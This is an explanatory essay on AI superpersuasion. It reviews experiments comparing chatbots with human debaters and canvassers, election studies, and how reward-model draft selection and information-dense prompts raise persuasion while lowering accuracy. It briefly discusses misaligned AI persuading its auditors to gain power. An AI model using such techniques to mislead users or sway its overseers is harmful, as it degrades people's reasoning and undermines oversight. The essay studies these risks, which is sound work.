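# Superpersuasion and the race to the bottom in collective reasoning

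## The claim and the ideas behind it

Superpersuasion is the ability of an AI system to change people's minds better than skilled human persuaders can. Since about 2020, researchers have asked what would happen if many organisations used such systems to compete with one another. Some suspect the competition could damage a whole population's ability to work out what is true, and so to steer its own future, even if nobody involved wanted that.

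Suppose a city will soon vote on a tram line, and the two campaigns are level in the polls. Each campaign could rent a chatbot that holds long text conversations with voters. If only one does, it gains perhaps two points, which is enough to win. Both would rather rely on leaflets and volunteers, but neither can be sure that the other will hold back, so both rent the chatbot. The gains cancel and the polls stay level. But the chatbots persuade best when they pack many factual claims into each conversation, and some of those claims about fares, traffic and house prices are false. A campaign that slows its chatbot down to check every claim loses ground to a rival that doesn't. By polling day, voters have heard more about trams than ever before but also believe more false things about them, which neither campaign wanted.

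There is evidence for the individual parts of this story. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, describe rival campaigns that target the same audiences, and political campaigns that send billions of text messages each election cycle. In their experiments, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's views more. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

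Two terms from economics describe what goes wrong in the tram vote. A race to the bottom is competition in which each actor gains by lowering a standard that all of them, or the public, would be better off keeping, as when newspapers drop fact-checking to publish first. An externality is a harm that an action does to people who had no part in choosing it, like the smoke from a factory. When a voter repeats a campaign's false claim about the fare to a neighbour, the harm falls on the neighbour rather than the campaign. Rivalry alone doesn't produce this result. If voters noticed false claims and voted against the campaigns that made them, the same rivalry would push both campaigns to check their facts.

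### What the terms mean

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A friend who talks someone into seeing a dentist persuades, and so does a swindler. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense. It separates persuasion from coercion, which works through threats and other "irresistible incentives", and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. It also distinguishes two kinds of persuasion: rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation.

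Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues give a more exact test for AI output. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. It must do so in a way that is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but a companion app may also manipulate a user without making any false statements, by exploiting their loneliness to sell a subscription.

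That test leaves out intent. Some of the philosophical accounts behind it treat manipulation as something a person does deliberately and covertly, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues ask what effect the output is likely to have. By their definition, the tram chatbots can manipulate voters even though nobody built them to lie.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that fair and unfair persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body. A chatbot that produces thirty claims about trams, four of them wrong, similarly mixes the two, since its output has the form of a reasoned case but misrepresents the facts. Fair persuasion can also cause harm. Someone may use good arguments to persuade a babysitter to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither the persuader nor the babysitter knows the child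 is allergic to an ingredient. So sorting messages into fair and unfair is not enough to determine whether a population ends up better informed.

The word superpersuasion covers two very different abilities. Expert-level superpersuasion means out-persuading the best human persuaders under the same conditions. AI systems have it in text conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found them more persuasive on policy questions than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had three weeks' notice. Strong superpersuasion is the hypothetical ability to bring most people to most beliefs, against their evidence and interests. A system that had it could talk most homeowners into giving their house to a stranger. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to this. Much confusion arises because people hear about the expert-level ability and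 picture the strong one.

Superpersuasion can do harm even if nobody is gullible. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, considers systems that are far more persuasive than humans but not reliably truthful. If such systems can build a convincing case for almost anything, a convincing case is poor evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which removes the reason for trusting an argument without rebutting it. Someone who hears an excellent argument for a pension plan, but knows the same system could have argued equally well for a rival plan, has learned little about which plan is better. They might sensibly stop listening to arguments, which would protect them from false conclusions but also cut them off from true ones.

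Collective epistemics are the ways a population finds, checks, shares and acts on information, and how reliably they lead to true beliefs. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and maintain a healthy information environment. When a town's water goes bad, a resident might notice the smell, a laboratory test a sample, the local paper print the result and the council pay for a new filter. If the paper closes, the town gets worse at finding and fixing such problems, even though its residents are as clever as before. AI could make the town better at this. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI might affect people's grasp of what is true, imagines tools that flag misleading posts and trace any claim back to its source.

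Disempowerment can be collective or personal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the collective form, in which humanity loses influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI takes over human roles. For instance, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. At the end of this process, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

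An individual is situationally disempowered when they end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might leave them wrongly believing that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't what they care about, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. They would count as disempowered even though they could still write their own comment, because the definition concerns what happens to people and not what they are capable of. Under this broad definition, a misprint in a timetable disempowers a traveller a little, and a voter misled about tram fares is disempowered too. The definition does not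 address the much larger question of whether the voter's city has lost any control over its future.

### A chain of six claims

Getting from a persuasive chatbot to a population that has lost its grip takes six claims, each resting on the ones before it.

1. AI persuades better than people do, at least in some of the settings where rivals compete for opinions.
2. What makes it persuasive does not depend on truth. If accurate messages reliably worked better, competitors would drift towards accuracy.
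3. Competition rewards using it. A campaign, seller or AI company that abstains loses ground, and audiences don't punish the ones that go ahead.
4. It reaches people at scale, outside paid experiments and often enough for the effects to matter.
5. Its effects on individuals add up to worse collective reasoning. They neither cancel out nor set off a correction.
6. Worse reasoning costs people control over the institutions that shape their lives.

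If any of the six claims is false, the whole argument is weaker. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, and treated the six as independent, would put the chance that all are true at 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent, and so would find the conclusion unlikely despite finding each step likely.

The sum is only a rough guide, since the claims are matters of degree and depend on one another. The better AI persuades, for example, the more a campaign loses by not using it. The claim that AI beats human persuaders may also matter less than its place at the top of the list suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are per viewing. A mediocre persuader that reaches everyone at almost no cost could therefore change public opinion more than a brilliant one that reaches few people.

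### Propaganda and AI takeover

Most public concern about persuasive AI is about people using it to mislead on purpose. Forethought's essay puts that danger under "the ugly", which covers malicious actors who use AI to disrupt other people's understanding through propaganda, sabotage of fact-finding tools or surveillance. "The bad" covers the ways AI could make the world harder to understand without anyone intending it. The race to the bottom belongs mostly there, though Forethought rightly says these harms fall on a spectrum. A company might train a chatbot to raise profits without considering how that affects the accuracy of its answers, and there is no sharp line between advertising and propaganda.

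Propaganda and a race to the bottom need different remedies. Propaganda has a culprit, so exposing or blocking the culprit helps. But if a regulator shut down one campaign's chatbot in the tram referendum, the other campaign would win, and every future campaign would still have the same reasons to rent one.

A different fear is that an AI system might itself use persuasion to gain power. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that such a system could sway the people who audit it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that people would have every incentive to believe a powerful AI, so the usual picture of a pushy salesman does not fit. The difficulty would be noticing that some of what the AI told them was off.

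The race to the bottom does not require an AI with plans of its own. Both tram chatbots only do what their campaigns ask, so making AI systems obedient to the people who deploy them would not remove the problem and might make it worse. The dangers can still reinforce one another, since a public that has become bad at telling true from false is an easier target for a propagandist or a scheming AI.

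### Where the idea came from

Kokotajlo (2020) opened *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, with an early version of the idea from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Dai imagined systems that take "any conclusion that you want to argue" and a target audience, and return the most convincing arguments for it. After that, Dai thought, nobody could join a discussion without risking having their values hijacked. Kokotajlo also quoted a reply from a commenter called Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in that world, and already judge speakers by whether they seem friendly because taking arguments at face value isn't safe. Kokotajlo predicted only a gradual decline in collective reasoning, but still thought it worth worrying about because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving its other problems.

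Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, added that the threat could arise without anyone aiming at persuasion, because training AI on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Barnes guessed that the threat from AI persuasion was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from AI systems that don't share human goals.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) turned these speculations into an academic argument about control. It defines AI persuasion as any change an AI system causes in its users' beliefs, and deliberately leaves out intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, though Google had no wish to persuade him of that.

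They had several reasons to expect AI to become good at persuasion. A system can produce many candidate replies and select the most persuasive, and it can continue a conversation without tiring for as long as the other person likes. They also saw disadvantages. AI has no body language and no first-hand experience (for example, of eating at a restaurant it recommends), and people often distrust new technology. The lack of body language presumably matters less in text messages, where human persuaders can't use it either.

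Burtell and Woodside argue that people could lose control if machines come to hold most of a society's persuasive power, because people's beliefs would then tend to follow those of the machines. People would depend on the small group that runs the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives favour, such as customers who are easy to predict and profitable to serve. Burtell and Woodside also expect false beliefs to spread more easily, because a persuasive system can quickly supply an elaborate story to explain away any fact that doesn't fit. The market offers only partial protection, because an AI company has good commercial reasons to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make its product look unreliable, but much weaker reasons to avoid those its users are unlikely to catch.

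This part of the paper is brief and reports no measurements. Burtell and Woodside start from a system more persuasive than 99 per cent of humans, and AI has since passed that mark in text conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new human persuader, drawn from any group they modelled, would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating it. It is still a conjecture that such systems would damage public conversation. A machine that delivers more information per minute than any canvasser might also leave people better informed, if enough of that information were true.

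Kulveit and colleagues later treated influence over opinion as part of a wider problem, in which AI displaces people from work, culture and government, and each loss makes the others harder to resist. By 2026 the subject had moved well beyond forum essays. Yang and colleagues, a group of thirty that includes the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, list persuasion and manipulation as one of three main ways AI could degrade collective reasoning. The others are people handing their thinking over to machines, and feedback loops in which humans and AI systems draw on a narrower and narrower range of ideas. Either could do damage even if the argument about persuasion is wrong.

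## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

The first of the six claims is that AI persuades better than people do in at least some settings. Researchers can test this fairly directly by asking volunteers for an opinion, having them talk with either a person or an AI system, and then asking for the opinion again. Most early experiments found no clear difference between the two. By 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversation, although most of its effect on people's opinions wore off within a year.

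### The early draws

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent received a short profile of the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

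When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81 per cent higher than in ordinary debates between two humans. This means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64 per cent of the time. That figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents and is not the share of participants it persuaded. In the other kinds of debate, participants tended to drift further towards the side they had been told to argue, so GPT-4 could do better by comparison without moving people far towards its own side. Without the profile, its lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance.

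The profile may have helped GPT-4 persuade people, but the experiment was too small to tell. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the profile than without it, and many readers took this as proof that AI persuades by tailoring its arguments to the individual. But an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error behind that comparison, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

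Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the seven studies they could find by May 2025 that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded twelve comparisons. To put these on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues divided the gap between the AI and human results by the typical variation in individual results, a measure called Hedges' g. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The pooled g was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09, so AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average.

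The results behind the average varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the comparisons was real rather than chance. Some of the studies used GPT-3, which was already old, and seven of the twelve comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed the AI model, the format and the topic together, conversation came out well ahead of single messages, but they warn against relying on this because they had only twelve data points. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 above its successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

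One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had already pointed to an AI lead. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two options per question. A persuader in a chat window pushed the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the participant chose the answer they were pushing. Participants chose the answer pushed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5 per cent of the time, and the answer pushed by the paid humans 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude's lead was widest when it pushed a wrong answer, which people accepted 46 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for humans. But Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while that of the human persuaders didn't. Liu and colleagues put this down to people discovering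 that Claude's advice was unreliable.

### Tests against experts

The humans in these studies were mostly ordinary people recruited online, so AI may have beaten only amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for the best human persuaders they could get and gave them money and time to prepare. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their analysis plans before collecting any data so that they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

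In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then matched them with a human or an AI system, without telling them which. The two exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, typically over about 14 minutes. The participant then rated the proposal again.

Some participants, called the active control group, instead chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. They did everything the others did except hear an argument, so any change in their ratings shows how much people's answers drift anyway. The attitude shift is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's starting rating. For example, a 13-point shift could take a group's average agreement from 45 to 58, but it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of people switched sides.

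AI produced a shift of about 13 points. The table shows how the human groups did, in points on the same scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

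The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The debaters had on average almost nine years of competitive experience. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations, and were paid £140 an hour to take part. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Talent clearly mattered, since the tournament winners shifted people's views about 50% more than the random laypeople did, but it wasn't enough to match the AI.

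Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments, because an average could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best human, a debater, achieved a shift of 9.9 points, four fewer than AI achieved in the same experiments. They adjusted each person's score towards the group average, because someone with only a dozen or so conversations can score highly by luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 scores were significantly above AI's, whereas about 16 would have been by chance if every human had been exactly as good as AI.

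AI led human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out disagreeing with the proposal, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move toward it. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

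The debaters learned to imitate it to some extent. Their messages became 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Before the coaching it had led the debaters by 6.0 points. (That figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it counts only the AI conversations in the first experiment, while the table combines those from all three.)

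Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied in under a second with 294 words. In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that took about as long to reply as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length.

The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day to make up for earlier misses. The new target is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of conversations, the next target is (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words.

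With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. So the AI was apparently no better than a coached champion at making a point in fifty words. Its earlier advantage came from writing five times as many words in almost no time.

This may help explain why earlier studies found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. Five of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages of fewer than 200 words. These conditions removed AI's main advantage, but the AI systems were also weaker than today's. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which mattered more.

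Humans might still compete with AI in settings where they can respond faster than they could in the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs would be faster than the debaters were. People also speak much faster than they type, so the gap could be narrower on the telephone or a doorstep.

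### More claims, more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more claims. They used an automated system to pick out every checkable claim the persuaders made and check it by searching the web. AI at full speed made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

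Participants' ratings fit this explanation. People who talked to the slowed-down AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 in each case. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but these differences were only about half as large, and they found the AI more human.

This is good evidence but not proof. Thirteen group averages are a small sample, and slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and its number of claims all at once. Long, instant replies might also persuade by leaving people less time to think of objections. Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that AI is more persuasive because it writes with great conviction. But in their own data, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did, and that adjusting for such language didn't reduce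 its lead. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on facts.

It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include a point that a particular person cares about. Or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. This last possibility is the most worrying for collective reasoning, because a persuader could then win people over by adding weak claims.

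Participants were very poor at noticing when claims were false. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 would mean that the two were unrelated and 1 would mean that suspicion rose exactly in step with inaccuracy. People who had heard a lot of false claims were therefore hardly more suspicious than people who had heard almost none.

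That finding describes people chatting with a stranger, with no opponent there to correct false claims. The voters in the tram referendum could come across a correction in a newspaper or from a neighbour, but the conversation itself would give them little reason to look for one.

### Real money

People give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, and those who change their answers may not change what they do. In the fourth experiment, participants talked for about ten minutes with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. This was familiar work for the canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023.

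People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, while those who talked to the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' effect. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did.

For this experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues changed Claude's instructions, telling it to concentrate on concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Earlier research had found that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. Claude's success suggests that AI's lead extends beyond opinions about policy, but participants were only giving away part of a bonus worth at most £1. Asking someone on a doorstep for £10 a month is harder, and canvassers may be better at it in person than when typing.

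### How long the effects last

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the proposals a second time. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main results.

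About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave people from the donation experiment another £1. They could no longer detect any influence from either the AI or the canvassers on how much people donated.

Ten months later, six-sevenths of AI's effect on opinions had gone, which is far from the lasting conversion that the word "superpersuasion" suggests. But the remaining effect of nearly two points is remarkable for one 14-minute conversation. It also makes it less likely that participants had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people have little reason to keep that up for ten months.

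With this kind of fading, a chatbot that talks to voters ten months before the tram referendum will have lost most of its effect by polling day, so each campaign has a reason to reach people late and repeatedly. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would tire of them. The behavior of the quiz takers who gradually stopped following Claude's advice suggests that people can become less receptive to an AI over time, at least when they find out that it misleads them.

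### Three national elections

Opinions on a little-discussed policy may be easier to change than a vote for president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they show how far AI can move voters but not whether a person could have done better.

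The 2,306 participants in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that the conversations moved people's preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of this shift remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

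Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, who were 2.2 points more likely to choose Trump. The gaps were much larger in Canada, at 8.4 points for the Liberal Mark Carney and 9.8 for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre. In Poland they were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Each figure compares two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so a single chatbot's effect is smaller. The pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by 2.1 points compared with what the same people had said before the conversation.

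The Canadian experiment also gives some of the best support for the idea that chatbots persuade people through information. Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The normal pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of people who would vote for Poilievre by 7.2 points, while the one told to avoid facts raised it by only 2.5. Because the researchers deliberately varied the use of facts, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between claims and persuasion. However, the same instruction made no clear difference to how many people said they would vote for Carney.

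Getting supporters to turn out was harder. In the United States, a chatbot that backed someone's preferred candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points. At least half of the participants were already certain they would vote, which left most with little room for an increase. In Canada, the chatbots had no clear overall effect on turnout, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to vote.

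AI shifted Americans' preference between Harris and Trump by 2 to 3 points, far less than the 13 points it achieved on British policy proposals, probably because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which most voters had presumably thought about less. Vargiu and Nai report that the effects there reached double digits. A vote on a tram line is more like the psychedelics measure than a presidential race, so persuasive AI may matter most in local referendums. Even in a presidential race, a shift of two points would be large for a campaign, since Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

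### What paid volunteers can show

These researchers assigned participants to persuaders at random, so they can be confident that the persuader caused the difference in opinions. They can be much less confident that the same thing would happen outside the experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because people sign up, agree to a long conversation, and read what the AI writes. Tadepalli adds that willing participants may not hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

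Attention matters even when comparing human and AI persuaders. A canvasser first has to stop someone from closing the door. Participants in the experiments were paid to stay, whether the persuader was a human or an AI, so the experiments didn't test a skill that canvassers have spent years practising and that a chatbot may lack.

Tadepalli's point about trust is weaker. Participants in the British experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so special trust in AI can't easily explain its lead. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, also knew it would try to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. As for weakly held views, AI did especially well with people who began by disagreeing, but a survey panel can't show how people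 who would never join one would react.

The British participants were also communicating with strangers in writing. People trust a friend or a family doctor in a way that they don't at first trust a debater or a chatbot. Meeting in person might help human persuaders too, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than as text.

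Every conversation also had just one persuader, arguing for one side, whereas the tram voters would hear from both campaigns. An experiment in which one chatbot moves opinion by 13 points doesn't measure what happens when an equally fluent chatbot argues the other side.

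## What makes AI persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

The second of the six claims is that what makes AI persuasive doesn't depend on truth. Experiments mostly support this, although results for the newest models are more mixed.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which features make chatbots persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, who also led the 2026 contests with debaters, and his colleagues ran three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once. In each persuasive conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average, one of 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and whether it was given information about the participant, so they could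 measure how much each feature added to persuasion.

### Four levers

The table shows the gains, in points on the same 0 to 100 scale of agreement as in the debater experiments.

| Lever | Attitude shift without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Instructions to argue with information | 8.3 | 2.3 |
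| Training for persuasion, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

Researchers gave open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same training in conversation so that size was the main difference between them, and the bigger models persuaded better. Size barely predicted persuasiveness among commercial models, which each company trains further in its own way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions further than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. The two versions are probably the same size, so the improvement presumably came from post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. That improvement was slightly larger than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

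Personalisation mattered least in these experiments, much less than what the model said to everybody. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. The researchers also trained models on conversations that included this information, but no method of personalisation added more than one point. Public worry about political technology has centred on personalisation since 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became famous for its claims about targeting individual voters.

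There were eight versions of the prompt, the instructions given to the model. A plain prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told it to lead with evidence, data and research that the person was unlikely to know, and made it 27 per cent more persuasive than the plain prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the person's views, both of which researchers had tested with human canvassers, were less persuasive than the plain prompt.

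Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness among all the versions tested, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The same link appeared in the later experiments with human persuaders.

### How a reward model chooses replies

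The remaining factor is post-training models specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods. In the simpler one, they trained open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made no clear difference to how persuasive the models were.

The other method used a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It worked like this:

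1. The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. For each one, they knew the participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, ending after the first exchange, the second, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. As extra practice, it also predicted the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These side tasks helped to stop it from learning flukes in the data.
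4. In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies to each message from a participant. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the winner.

The reward model scores each draft based on the conversation so far, and the system sends the draft with the highest score. The chatbot that writes the drafts doesn't change, so the method also works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

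Choosing the best of several drafts helps more when the drafts differ more in persuasiveness. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of twelve will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft, and the best of twenty about 1.9. The reward model helped commercial models little, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect this is because those models' answers vary less from one draft to the next.

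Using a reward model helped weak models most. With one, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which is roughly the 51 per cent that the study reports as the largest gain from post-training.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of the model with web search to score each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. The model's scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

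Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion mostly lowered that share. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the other prompts. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The GPT-4o update that added 3.5 points of persuasion cut the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Adding the reward model to the Llama models lowered their accuracy by only about 2 points. Imitation, which had not increased persuasion, made the models about 5 points more accurate.

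The researchers also picked the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, prompt and training should have been the most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

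A person in one of the most persuasive conversations heard roughly seven false claims instead of one, and about sixteen true claims instead of five. Whether that leaves someone better or worse informed depends on which claims they remember and act on, which the study didn't measure.

### How falsehood creeps in

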